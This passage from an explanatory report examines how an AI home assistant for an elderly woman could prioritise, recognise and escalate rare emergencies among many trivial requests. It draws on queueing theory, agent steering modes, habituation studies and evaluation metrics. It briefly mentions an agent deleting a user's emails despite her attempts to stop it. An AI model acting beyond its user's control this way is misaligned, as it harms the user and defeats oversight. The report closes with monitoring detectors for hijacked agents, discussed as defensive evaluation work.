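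A single long task can delay urgent calls more than many short ones. Suppose 11 of the 12 calls take one minute each and the other, a grocery order, takes 37. The average is still four minutes and the load is still 0.8, but R rises to 11.5 minutes. An urgent call with priority would now wait that long on average, and in first-come order it would wait nearly an hour. With preemption, it would still start almost at once.

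Moving one call forward always delays others. Virtamo gives a theorem by Kleinrock that, without interruptions, the sum of each class's average wait multiplied by its load is the same whatever order the calls are handled in. In the woman's case, the delay to other calls is tiny, because only one call in 20,000 needs to move ahead.

### What happens to an emergency that looks routine?

These waits apply only if the assistant knows which calls are urgent. An emergency it fails to recognize waits with the routine calls and may still get the wrong answer when its turn comes. The table shows the average waits if the assistant misses one emergency in five.

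| Rule | Recognised emergency | Missed emergency | Average over all emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Priority without interruption | 3.2 minutes | 16 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Preemption | About zero | 16 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

With preemption, missed emergencies account for nearly all of the remaining wait. Better queueing can't reduce it much further, but a looser threshold for urgency might. Suppose the assistant treats 10 percent of trivial calls as urgent and in return misses only 5 percent of emergencies. Without interruption, the average wait for an emergency falls from 5.8 to about 4.2 minutes, even though recognised emergencies share the front of the line with some trivial calls. This stops working if the assistant flags too many trivial calls. If it treated half of them as urgent, a recognised emergency would wait 5.3 minutes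 and a missed one 27. If it treated every call as urgent, the wait would return to 16 minutes for all of them.

The assistant can rank calls by their probability of being urgent instead of dividing them into two groups. In *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, Argon and Ziya (2009) studied a service where it is uncertain which customers are important, but each has an estimated probability of being so. If the harm from waiting grows steadily with time, serving the customer with the highest probability first works better than using any fixed number of priority classes. The woman's "I don't feel right today" might have a 1 in 250 chance of being an emergency, which is too low for the urgent group in many systems, but it would still be handled before the call about the bins.

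Compared with sorting calls into two groups, ranking them on a continuous scale shortens the wait for a missed emergency that still ranks fairly high, but lengthens it for one that ranks at the bottom. *The M/G/1 priority system*, a set of lecture notes, gives the wait under continuous ranking as R / (1 − load ranked ahead)². In the busy hour, an emergency that ranks above 90 percent of other calls waits 3.8 minutes. One that ranks at the very bottom, as the remark about the crossword might, waits 80 minutes, compared with 16 in a two-group system, because every call that arrives in the meantime goes ahead of it.

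Argon and Ziya also simulated harm that grows with the square of the waiting time, so each extra minute is worse than the last. Strict ranking then performed poorly, probably because it ignores how long anyone has waited, while using two classes worked well. Van der Zee and Theil (1961), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification*, put customers they couldn't confidently classify into a separate "mixed" group, an approach that also suits uncertain calls.

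Sorting also takes time. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022) point out in *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* that a service may learn how important a customer is only by investigating first. If the woman's assistant spent an extra ten seconds assessing each call in the busy hour, the average routine wait would rise from 16 to about 20 minutes. A separate copy of the model could assess the calls without adding to the queue.

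### Calls that never get their turn

A low-priority task may wait indefinitely if higher-priority work keeps arriving. Computer scientists call this starvation. Emergencies in the woman's house are too rare to cause it. But if her spoken requests always go ahead of scheduled tasks, and she makes many in one afternoon, they could delay the check on whether she has taken her tablets.

If more work arrives than the assistant can finish, some tasks are certain to starve. Virtamo notes that the queues below some priority level then grow without limit. Cobham originally stated that his single-server formula still applied in that situation, but he withdrew the statement in *Letter to the Editor* (1955) after a colleague spotted the error.

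The usual remedy is to raise a task's priority as it waits. In a scheme that Kleinrock proposed in 1964, customers earn points while they wait, urgent ones faster than routine ones, and the customer with the most points is served next. *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue* (Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins, 2013) gives an example in which urgent customers earn one point per unit of time and routine ones earn half a point. When the server becomes free, a routine customer who has waited 11 units has 5.5 points and goes ahead of an urgent customer who has waited four units and has four points.

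Stanford and colleagues had emergency departments in mind, where each level of urgency has its own waiting-time target. Canadian hospitals aim to see 95 percent of level 2 patients within 15 minutes and 80 percent of level 5 patients within two hours. Strict priority might exceed the level 2 target but miss the level 5 target.

But Kleinrock's scheme has a serious fault in emergencies. A possible stroke would start with no points and might wait behind an old question about bins. One fix is to give emergencies a head start. Stanford and colleagues describe a simulation by Hay and colleagues in which each patient's starting score depends on their class. It matched a real emergency department better than fixed priorities did. If emergencies started with 1,000 points and every call gained one point a minute, a trivial call could get ahead of an emergency only by having waited almost 17 hours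 longer. Rising priority would also help any emergency that the assistant had ranked at the bottom by mistake, since it would move up as it waited.

Operating systems have the same problem when many programs share a processor. In *Scheduling*, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2023) describe a cruder solution, moving every job to the top priority level at regular intervals, about once a second in Solaris. They admit that nobody knows a principled way to choose the interval. An assistant that copied this would briefly give a call about the bins the same priority as one about a stroke, so it would need a higher level reserved for emergencies. Many schedulers similarly reserve their highest levels for the operating system's own work.

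OpenClaw limits queue-jumping by time. When tasks compete for a free slot, a foreground task can go ahead of a normal task that joined the queue up to 15 seconds earlier, or a background task that joined up to 30 seconds earlier. This keeps lower-priority tasks from waiting indefinitely, but it would also make an emergency wait behind a normal task that joined 20 seconds before it. One household would rarely face this delay, because it would rarely fill all the slots, of which there are at least eight by default.

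Heartbeats, the scheduled checks, usually come last. In Nous Research's Hermes agent, a heartbeat waits until no user messages remain in the queue. If several checks come due in the meantime, Hermes runs only one. At the busy hour's load, a heartbeat would wait about 80 minutes on average, the same as the lowest-ranked call. OpenClaw skips routine checks that come due while the assistant is busy and waits for the next interval. An assistant that is busy 80 percent of the time would complete only one check in five, so half-hourly checks would run two and a half hours apart on average.

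Such gaps are least worrying while the woman is talking, because the assistant can tell she is conscious. They matter more if the assistant is busy with a long task of its own while she lies on the floor.

### When do current assistants first read a new message?

An assistant can't prioritize a message until something has read it. OpenClaw (OpenClaw documentation, *Steering queue*) and Hermes (Nous Research, *CLI Interface*) let the owner choose what happens when a message arrives during a task.

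| Setting | When the model first reads the message | What happens to the current task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, steer (default) | When the tools now running finish, before the model's next decision | It continues unless the model changes course |
| OpenClaw, followup | After the task ends and any earlier messages have had their turn | It finishes |
| OpenClaw, collect | After the task ends and a half-second pause, together with other waiting messages | It finishes |
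| OpenClaw, interrupt | Once the software has stopped the task | The software abandons it |
| Hermes, interrupt (default) | At once if the model is writing or running a terminal command, otherwise when the running tools finish | The model reconsiders it, with completed work kept |
| Hermes, steer | After the next tool call | It continues unless the model changes course |
| Hermes, queue | After the task ends | It finishes |

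By default, the coding agent Kiro reads a new message at the next safe point in its work, which is called steering. GitHub's toolkit for building on its Copilot agent queues messages in the order they arrive unless the developer asks for steering.

None of these settings depends on what the message contains. "Is it bin day?" redirects a task just as the remark about the arm does. The modes determine how soon the model reads each message, and the model must then identify the urgent ones. OpenClaw's interrupt mode could even interrupt the response to an emergency. Suppose the woman mentions her arm, the assistant starts ringing her daughter, and the woman then asks about the bins. The software aborts the run that was making the call so that it can handle the newest message. The earlier remark may still be in the conversation, but the model would have to pick it up and start the call again.

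A slow tool can delay a new message for a long time, even in OpenClaw's steer mode. Suppose the assistant is three minutes into a 12-minute grocery order. If the order is 12 one-minute tool calls in sequence, steer mode lets the current call finish, skips the rest and shows the model the message within a minute. In followup mode, the message waits nine minutes. If the order is a single 12-minute tool call, or a batch of calls that run in parallel, the message may wait nine minutes in steer mode too. OpenClaw has no default time limit on this wait.

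OpenClaw's web interface has a "Send now" link that stops some running tools early, but not those that can't stop safely. The link would be little use to someone speaking from across the room. Hermes avoids one common delay by moving a long terminal command to the background, so the model can read the message while the command runs.

Breaking long tasks into short steps would help under most of these settings. Virtamo describes the same method in data networks, where equipment cuts long packets into small cells so that an urgent packet waits only for the cell being sent. If the assistant split its four-minute tasks into five-second steps and checked for urgent calls between them, a recognised emergency in the busy hour would wait about two seconds on average, without interrupting any step.

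By default, OpenClaw holds up to 20 waiting messages per session. When the queue is full, it replaces the oldest messages with short summaries, so an urgent message the model hasn't read yet could reach it only as a summary.

### What more copies solve

Running several copies of the model shortens waits more than any of these settings. When calls are handled first come, first served, the average wait in the busy hour drops from 16 minutes to about 46 seconds with two copies sharing one queue, and to about six seconds with three. Emergencies that the software fails to recognise benefit as much as those it recognises, because the shorter wait doesn't depend on identifying urgent calls.

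The arithmetic assumes that any copy can take any call, which is often untrue within one conversation. OpenClaw runs separate sessions in parallel but handles each session's messages one at a time, so that two runs don't conflict over the same records. Hermes can start background sessions, but according to Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway*, each receives only the prompt it was given and none of the current chat. Hermes also has a command for asking a side question about the current conversation without interrupting it, which is closer to what the woman would need.

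It would be sensible to give one copy of the assistant the long tasks and keep another free to read each new call as it arrives, with at least the last few exchanges for context. The second copy would rarely be busy and could judge each call's urgency before it joined any queue.

Some resources are limited no matter how many copies of the assistant are running. The woman can listen to only one voice at a time, so a copy asking whether she can lift both arms must be able to silence another asking which brand of tea she wants. Her phone may handle only one call at a time. Two copies that share her bank account or grocery basket could each place the same order, or one could cancel a change the other had just made. Requests for these resources still need a queue, and emergencies should go first.

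### Stopping safely and going back

How easily work can be interrupted depends on the task. *The M/G/1 priority system* notes that interrupting a machine can mean setting it up again or even destroying the product, whereas people can often switch jobs easily. An assistant can stop comparing prices at any moment, but stopping just after it submits a payment may leave it unclear whether the payment went through.

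The safest place to stop a purchase is therefore before payment, or after the shop has confirmed it and the assistant has saved the confirmation. But the emergency shouldn't wait for that. One copy could start dealing with the woman's arm while the software lets the payment finish, much as Hermes does with terminal commands.

Sending the assistant a message asking it to stop does not reliably stop it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software may queue such a message or steer it into a task, and neither confirms that the work has stopped. A dedicated stop command uses a separate route and reports the actual outcome. A control like that on her phone would have helped Summer Yue while her agent was deleting emails. The woman would need a spoken version that works without the model having to interpret it.

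To resume an interrupted task, an assistant needs a record of what it had done. In steer mode, OpenClaw marks every skipped tool call as not run, so the model can identify which items it never added to the basket. Hermes keeps completed work in the conversation and can restore files to an earlier checkpoint, though a checkpoint can't undo a sent email or a payment. OpenClaw's interrupt mode does not resume the old task, so somebody has to ask for it again.

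Without such a record, the assistant has to restart any task that is interrupted. *Preemptive Repeat Priority Queues as a Special Case of the Multipurpose Server* analyses queues in which each interruption wastes the work done so far. The waste depends heavily on how often interruptions come. If a 30-minute task had to restart whenever the woman spoke, and she spoke at random about every five minutes, it would take more than 33 hours of work on average. With one interruption per waking day, it would take about 30.5 minutes on average.

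The assistant can therefore interrupt itself for many calls that turn out to be trivial, as long as it doesn't do so for all of them. Pausing a grocery order to ask about her arm takes a few seconds and disturbs nobody else, so the threshold for pausing can be much lower than for alerting her daughter.

The assistant should be slower to resume an interrupted task after a real emergency. When the ambulance call ends, the woman still needs someone to stay on the line with her, and a question about tea would be unwelcome. The unfinished task may also matter more. If the assistant was renewing her prescription when her arm went weak, her daughter needs to know that the order never went through.

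## What keeps the response to urgent calls from fading?

Putting urgent calls first helps only if the assistant still recognises them after months of trivial ones, and if somebody still reacts to its alerts. Most of the evidence on how to sustain both comes from studies of people, often people searching images for rare targets, so applying it to a language model requires an extra inference.

### Reading each call without its history

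If a model copies its own calm replies, the simplest remedy is to hide them. A second instance of the model can check urgency by reading each new call in a fresh context and deciding only whether it might be an emergency. Because each check starts fresh, the second instance has no calm replies to copy, even after 199 trivial calls.

Huang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.2 and Irarrázaval's experience with his email assistant both support this idea, though neither involved emergencies.

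The check takes little compute, since it needs only one short extra run of the model per call. Its main drawback is that it lacks facts that can make a call urgent. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) tells models in its instructions that two patients with the same symptoms may have different needs because of an earlier diagnosis. The woman's small stroke last year makes a funny arm more worrying, and an answer such as "Yes, a bit worse" can't be understood without the question.

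The software could therefore give the check her age, diagnoses and medicines, along with the assistant's last question. It would leave out the assistant's other replies and any stored conclusion such as "often feels unwell in the morning, passes by itself".

An instruction saying that emergencies are extremely rare could also make the check miss more of them without making it better at recognising them. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models had to tell AI-written text from human writing. Stating how common AI text was mainly moved their threshold for calling a text AI-written, and left their ability to tell the two apart roughly the same. The order of the answer options also moved the threshold. An instruction about rarity would have this effect on the check if models judge urgency in the same way.

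### Two readings, either of which can raise the alarm

The assistant can read every call both with and without the history, and act if either reading suggests an emergency.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the reading with history catches 90 percent of emergencies at first but only 60 percent once calm replies have built up. The reading without history catches 80 percent because it lacks some facts, but that rate stays steady because it has no earlier replies to copy. Each wrongly flags 0.5 percent of trivial calls, or one a day. How many emergencies the two readings catch together depends on whether they miss the same ones.

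| Who can raise the alarm | Missed at first | Missed after fading | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reading with history | 10% | 40% | 1 |
| Only the reading without history | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Either, if their mistakes are unrelated | 2% | 8% | 2 |
| Either, if they miss the same emergencies as far as possible | 10% | 20% | 1 to 2 |

The last row is the worst case. However much their mistakes overlap, the two readings together never miss more emergencies than the better one alone, so the reading without history limits how many are missed when the other becomes less responsive.

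Even before the response fades, the second reading may not be worth its false alarms. If the reading with history instead used a looser threshold and raised two false alarms a day, it would miss about 6 percent of emergencies, assuming normal distributions. Two readings would miss fewer than that if their mistakes were unrelated, but more if they both missed the same calls.

People who check the same images tend to make the same mistakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which one searcher usually missed the targets that the other had missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on using two searchers as mixed. Two copies of one model would probably miss the same urgent calls too, so using a different company's model for the second reading may help.

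The rule for combining the readings also matters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51 percent of them, and taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate slightly. If any one reader can raise the alarm, the group can't miss more than its average member does, although it will raise more false alarms.

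If the assistant asks the woman a question before alerting anyone, most of those false alarms never reach her daughter. If one harmless case in ten gets a worrying answer, as assumed earlier, two false alarms a day lead to about 20 false alerts in 100 days.

### Fewer trivial calls

The assistant can anticipate some trivial calls, for example by mentioning bin day the evening before. It can also combine routine messages, such as appointment changes and pharmacy texts, into one summary at teatime. Hourly rounds on hospital wards worked in a similar way. They also reduced calls, but were not shown to speed up responses to the urgent ones.

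Fewer calls would leave fewer calm replies in the model's context and make compaction less frequent. This should not change how the model judges a report of chest pain, because the number of unrelated calls cancels out of that calculation. The daughter may benefit more, because she has less reason to start ignoring the assistant's messages if it sends her one summary on Sunday instead of a routine note every day.

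An assistant that anticipates the woman's needs also interrupts her. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, note that badly timed interruptions can lead people to ignore an assistant's suggestions or switch them off. They trained an assistant on simulated weeks in the lives of 1,000 invented people, then let it adapt to each user's feedback, such as comments on timing and tone. In a study with 34 real participants, satisfaction and trust rose as the assistant adapted. This suggests that adapting to feedback can make anticipation tolerable, but the participants were responding to everyday scenarios, so the study offers little evidence about urgent calls.

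Batching can delay an important message, so the urgency check has to run on each message before the software holds it back. A text about a recall of the woman's heart tablets should not wait until teatime.

### A channel that only emergencies use

Habituation is fairly specific to the stimulus, so people should respond better to an alert that doesn't resemble their other notifications. For the daughter, an emergency channel could be a phone call with its own ringtone that sounds even when her phone is on silent.

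The closest evidence is that people heeded security warnings for longer when the warnings' appearance kept changing. But a new ringtone will become familiar within months unless it rarely sounds.

Even if the assistant took two readings and asked a question before each alert, the daughter would still receive about 20 false alerts for every real one. A special ringtone would not stop her from learning to distrust the alerts, because this distrust comes from their usually being wrong, not from habituation. The assistant could keep the ringtone for the most likely emergencies and send the rest as texts, such as "Could you ring your mother this morning?" Some real emergencies would arrive as texts, so the assistant would need to follow up on those as well.

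The woman needs an emergency channel, such as a button or a fixed phrase, that rings a contact without waiting for a model to judge the call. This protects her if the model's judgement is poor. The channel can't replace the urgency check, because most of the people over 90 who fell alone and could not get up did not use the alarms they had.

### When nobody confirms receipt

An alert should ask its recipient to confirm, and the assistant should try someone else if the recipient doesn't. The confirmation has to come from a person. OpenClaw once treated an address as a delivery receipt, and even a real receipt shows only that the message reached a phone.

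Suppose the assistant tries the daughter, then a neighbour, then the woman's son, and waits five minutes for each. If each has an independent 70 percent chance of responding in time, the chance that nobody has responded falls from 30 percent after the first person to 9 percent after the second and 2.7 percent after the third. If none of them responds, the assistant calls an ambulance.

False alerts escalate in the same way. Of the 20 false alerts in 100 days, about six would reach the neighbour and two the son, and the assistant would call about two unnecessary ambulances a year. The assumption that contacts respond independently is also optimistic at three in the morning, when all of them may be asleep.

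Trying contacts one at a time makes it clear whose turn it is, which was the strength of the Ghent nurse-call design. But reaching the ambulance this way could take 15 minutes, far too long for a likely stroke. When there is a sign of immediate danger, the assistant should call the ambulance first and then tell the family. In less certain cases, it could add each new contact without dropping the earlier ones, and tell everybody as soon as one person agrees to go.

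### Practising on test emergencies

People who almost never meet a real emergency can practise on simulated ones. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The security officer then learns at once that it was a test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than those without it. But performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works.

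According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people miss fewer rare targets in laboratory experiments in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and only one worked. Chen and Howe describe that method. People searched 1,000 baggage images without feedback, and 2 percent of the images contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 extra images interrupted the task. Half of the images in each burst contained a target, and people were told after each image whether they had been right.

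With the bursts, people missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones. They also raised more false alarms, so the bursts had made them more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from non-targets. In two later studies, one of laboratory staff checking for cervical cancer and one of baggage screeners, people also got better at telling the two apart. The benefit seems to last for only a few dozen images, so an annual drill would probably do little.

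Becker and colleagues compared a burst of tests with tests scattered through the task. In their first experiment, students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of 250 displays. For 50 students, the researchers scattered 50 test displays, all containing a T, among the 250. The other 52 students got a single burst of 50 displays, half of which contained a T. Both methods helped students find more real targets without increasing false alarms. False alarms were rare throughout because the displays were simple, which may explain the difference from the baggage experiment.

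But when students looked for both a T and an O and the tests contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in tests. Similarly, a family that practises only for falls may be no quicker to recognise a stroke.

Chen and Howe asked whether tests could replace a second reader. The tests raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, and people were told about them in advance. In the more realistic of two experiments, people with tests found more targets than pairs of readers doing the same total work, but they also raised more false alarms. The groups were small, and there was no convincing evidence that tests made people better at telling images with a target from those without. Still, people became more willing to report a target even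 though they knew about the tests, which suggests that families would not have to be deceived.

### Changing the practice without changing the job

Epping and colleagues separated the effect of practice from the effect of real rarity in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were practice images with known answers, and people received immediate feedback on them. They received no feedback on the ordinary images, 20 percent of which showed cancerous cells in every group. The share of practice images showing cancer was 20 percent for some groups and 50 percent for the others.

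When cancer appeared in the practice images at its natural rate, people missed around 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells among the ordinary images. When half the practice images showed cancer, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The practice caused this change, since cancer was equally common among the ordinary images in both conditions. Counting practice and ordinary images together, the half-cancer practice raised the share showing cancer only from 20 to 30 percent.

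The researchers also trained image-recognition models on the labels. Models trained on yes-or-no labels from people who practised at the natural rate missed 24 percent of cancerous cells, while the labels missed 28 percent. Models trained on labels from people who had balanced practice missed fewer. This is evidence that a bias caused by rarity can pass from people into a model. If a developer trains an assistant on people's judgements of which calls are urgent, it matters how often those people saw an emergency while they were learning the task.

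A mathematical correction worked even better than balanced practice in one respect. Some people gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers used the practice images to adjust those probabilities. Adjusting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to about 60 percent, but pooling the adjusted answers and correcting the pooled result again reduced misses to about 9 percent, with false alarms near 3 percent. One household has even less data than one labeller, so a developer would have to correct an assistant's estimates using cases from many homes.

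Epping and colleagues advise keeping two sets of known cases, one for practice and one for testing. The practice set can contain as many rare cases as the learner needs, while the test set should match real conditions.

### Would tests work for a family, or for a model?

A security officer can respond to a test in a few seconds, but a test could frighten the daughter and send her driving across town. Her tests should end as soon as she confirms the alert. She would still practise the step most likely to fail, but wouldn't have to leave work.

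A few tests might achieve most of the benefit. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* reports that players of a baggage-screening game detected items more often as the items became more frequent. The relationship was logarithmic, so each tenfold rise in frequency added about the same amount to the detection rate. If that held for alerts, adding nine tests for every real emergency would produce one such increase, and a second would require 90 more tests.

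Tests also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate test images from their own airport. Officers there normally detected 88 percent of the test images, but those surveyed judged that 34 percent contained visible flaws or unrealistic scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers could learn to spot these flaws without learning to spot real threats. Similarly, the daughter could learn that tests always come on the first of the month.

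A deployed model can't practise as a person does, but a test emergency in its context would act as a worked example. In the earlier arithmetic about a careful and a careless assistant, a single proper response to an emergency would rule out the careless one. This is an inference from how models use examples, and the studies above didn't test it. Compaction could turn the test into a false note that the woman has had a stroke, so the software should label tests clearly and keep them out of her medical history.

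### What an assistant may learn from being dismissed

The remedies described so far would achieve little if the assistant learned from everyday dismissals that users don't want to hear about danger. But it should learn something from those dismissals, or users will find it too annoying to live with.

| What happens | What the assistant may learn | What it should not learn |
|---|---|---|
| The woman dismisses forty suggestions to stretch | To suggest stretching less often, or never | To stay silent when she has not moved since breakfast |
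| She says, "Stop asking about my chest every time" | To word the question differently | To treat chest pain as trivial |
| Her daughter ignores texts during office hours | To ring instead, or try the neighbour first | To stop sending alerts |

Current assistants are not good at limiting such lessons to the situations where they apply. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants remember how people want to be helped. A language model played four users based on television characters, each for 99 sessions. The users did not name the setting they wanted, so the assistants had to infer it from reactions, such as an objection to an unprompted reminder.

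Assistants without memory chose the right behaviour 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 45.2 percent for guessing. Memory systems that searched past conversations did no better. In a sample of 334 cases, they retrieved a relevant preference only seven times. Keeping notes in a file that the model always reads raised the score to 59.2 percent.

But the file also led assistants to apply preferences in the wrong situations. When a user wanted different behaviour at work and at home, assistants with the file got both right only 14.4 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent without memory. One user asked in a personal session to deal with one task at a time, and most of the assistants then applied the rule at work. The study concerned everyday tasks, but the same kind of error could lead an assistant that was told "don't remind me to stretch" to stop asking how the user feels.

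Writing a limit into the notes may not prevent this. Li and colleagues also gave assistants the correct preference directly. In the five hardest settings, when assistants selected the right preference, their behaviour matched it only 60 percent of the time. For example, an assistant that had chosen to hide its reasoning still listed three reasons for its answer. It would be safer for the software to run the urgency check on every call and never load learned preferences into that check.

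Some people will object that this overrides the woman's wishes. She is an adult, and she may reasonably prefer a slightly higher risk of a missed stroke to years of questions about her health. If she has dismissed forty questions, a developer who keeps asking puts the company's judgement above hers.

The objection is right about decisions she has actually made. If she says, while well and after hearing the risks, that she does not want questions about her chest, the assistant should stop asking them. Dismissing a question during a crossword is much weaker evidence of what she wants. She may mean "not now", and her dismissal gives almost no indication of whether she would want help with a stroke. So the limit should apply to what the assistant infers from dismissals, and she should remain free to change its behaviour by explicit instruction.

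She must also be able to change her mind, perhaps after a fall. In the same study, when a preference changed, assistants that kept notes in files matched it both before and after the change only 25.4 percent of the time. Her explicit choices therefore belong on a settings page that she can read, as can her daughter if she agrees, with a reminder to review them.

Respecting her preferences about timing and wording also protects her safety, because she can always unplug the device. In the earlier example, asking questions after weaker signs raised the share of emergencies that led to an alert from 90 to 94 percent, but it meant asking four questions a day. If the extra questions led more than about 4 percent of users to unplug their assistants, and those users had as many emergencies as everyone else, fewer emergencies would lead to an alert than before.

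## How can the response to rare emergencies be measured?

The 94 percent in that example was an assumption, and watching one home could never confirm it. To show with 95 percent confidence that the woman's assistant misses fewer than 1 percent of emergencies, a developer would need to see it handle about 300 in a row correctly. An assistant that missed exactly 1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of doing this, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At one emergency every 100 days, observing 300 in one home would take 82 years. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 470 emergencies, or 130 years.

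Pooling many homes is much faster. A thousand homes like hers would have 300 emergencies in a month, or in about six months at the rate in the Berlin study. Noticing the misses is harder. An assistant that misses 5 percent of emergencies misses one in every 400,000 calls, so staff who read a random sample of dismissed calls would almost never find one. It would be better to start from hospital admissions and, with the patients' permission, read what each person said to the assistant in the hours before.

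That would show how often the assistant misses real emergencies, but not whether trivial calls caused the misses, because people who call more may also be older, lonelier or vaguer about their symptoms. To find the cause, researchers have to control what the model reads before the emergency.

### Do trivial calls cause misses?

The basic experiment gives a model the same emergency after 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 trivial calls. For the woman, 1,000 calls is five days' worth. Explaining any rise in missed emergencies requires several kinds of history.

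| Before the emergency | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the model misses this emergency anyway |
| Varied trivial calls | Whether misses rise with the number of calls |
| The same trivial call, over and over | Whether sameness makes it worse |
| Unrelated text of equal length | Whether length alone explains the rise |

The model should write its own replies to the trivial calls, even though filling the history with template answers takes less compute. In Mao's experiment, the one pattern that looked like self-copying never appeared when software had written most of the earlier turns.

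Half the emergencies should resemble the earlier calls and half should not, since specificity is one of the tests of habituation. Each emergency should be tested both ways, because a vague report of feeling unwell is harder to recognise than a kitchen fire, whatever came before it. For example, chest pain and smoke could each follow a run of harmless chest pains in one history and a run of burnt toast in another. Some loss of urgency after many false reports of chest pain is reasonable, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but asking no question at all would still count as a miss.

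The number of trials depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect. The usual formula for comparing two miss rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5 to 10 percent takes about 430 trials per condition, and detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300. These figures use a z-value of 1.96, which limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5 percent, and a z-value of 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of finding one that is.

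The 430 emergencies all have to be different. Running one emergency 430 times would measure the response to that emergency precisely but reveal little about the others. The disputed 52 percent figure for ChatGPT Health has a similar limitation because it came from only two illnesses. Using the same emergencies in every condition helps because researchers can count how many the model caught without a history but missed with one. If the history causes some misses but never prevents any, about 160 emergencies could be enough.

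The full experiment has ten histories (one empty, and three kinds at three lengths) and two types of emergency, so it needs 20 × 430 = 8,600 replies. If each trivial call and its answer take 100 tokens, the model processes nearly 290 million tokens, about nine-tenths of them in the 1,000-call conditions. That is a lot for one researcher but modest for a company that sells assistants.

After five days, a deployed assistant would have compacted the 1,000 calls in its context, saved notes and run about 240 heartbeats. A second version of the experiment should therefore use the whole system, with a simulated clock so that the five days pass faster. *SCLATE* (2026) describes such a clock, which can run continuously or jump ahead. Agents' scheduled jobs and one memory system's nightly cleanup ran on the simulated time. In a check with 50 scenarios, every event arrived in the right order and within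 two seconds of its scheduled time.

If misses rise only in the second version, the summaries and notes are the likely causes, and hiding the model's calm replies would not fix the misses.

### What should a test count?

A looser alarm threshold raises the hit rate even if the detector is no better, so a fair comparison fixes the false-alarm rate first. *PROVIA* (2026) does this for a detector of mistakes in videos of tasks such as cooking. The researchers chose thresholds on one set of videos to allow 0.1, 0.5 or 1 false alarm per minute, then used the same thresholds on other videos and measured the share of mistakes caught. Even the lowest of these rates would produce 96 false alarms in the woman's 16 waking hours. A limit of one every ten days would be almost 1,000 times stricter.

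A false-alarm limit that strict is easier to check than the hit rate, because trivial calls are plentiful. One false alarm in ten days is 1 in 2,000 calls. By the same reasoning as before, 6,000 trivial calls without a false alarm would confirm that the assistant stays within the limit, and the woman makes that many in a month.

The second measure is the time until the first useful action, such as asking "Can you lift both arms?" rather than saying "Sorry to hear that." Averaging this time over only the emergencies in which an assistant acted would make an assistant that ignores difficult emergencies look better than it is. Suppose assistant A acts within 20 seconds in 80 percent of emergencies and never acts in the rest, while assistant B always takes a minute. A has the better average because the emergencies it missed aren't counted, but B is much safer. Reporting the share of all emergencies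 that got a useful action within one, five and 15 minutes avoids this problem.

How often alerts reach a person should be measured separately from how well the model recognises emergencies, because some emergencies are missed at every stage. If the microphone picks up 98 percent of emergency remarks, the model recognises 95 percent of those, the software sends 97 percent of the resulting alerts, and somebody answers 90 percent of them in time, help is on its way in only 81 percent of emergencies, compared with the 95 percent that a test of the model alone would show.

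The experiment's main result is how much each measure changes between no trivial calls and 1,000. If misses rise, the false alarms can show whether the cause is a stricter threshold or worse discrimination, as they can for people on a long watch.

### How a good score can hide thousands of false alarms

Developers often summarise a detector's performance with a score called AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how common real cases are, so it is useful for comparing detectors but can mislead as a prediction of how well one will work in everyday use.

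*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) gives the example of one of its detectors, which looks for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. The detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77.1 percent of attacks and flagged 19.2 percent of harmless sessions. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are real, follows from those two rates and the base rate, by the formula used earlier to find the chance that a report of chest pain is an emergency. If 2 percent of sessions are attacks, precision is 7.6 percent, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the woman's base rate of 1 in 20,000, the same detector would produce about 5,000 false alerts for every true one, or 38 false alerts a day.

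Overall accuracy is misleading here too. At a 2 percent attack rate, this detector would be about 81 percent accurate, while one that never raised an alert would be 98 percent accurate.

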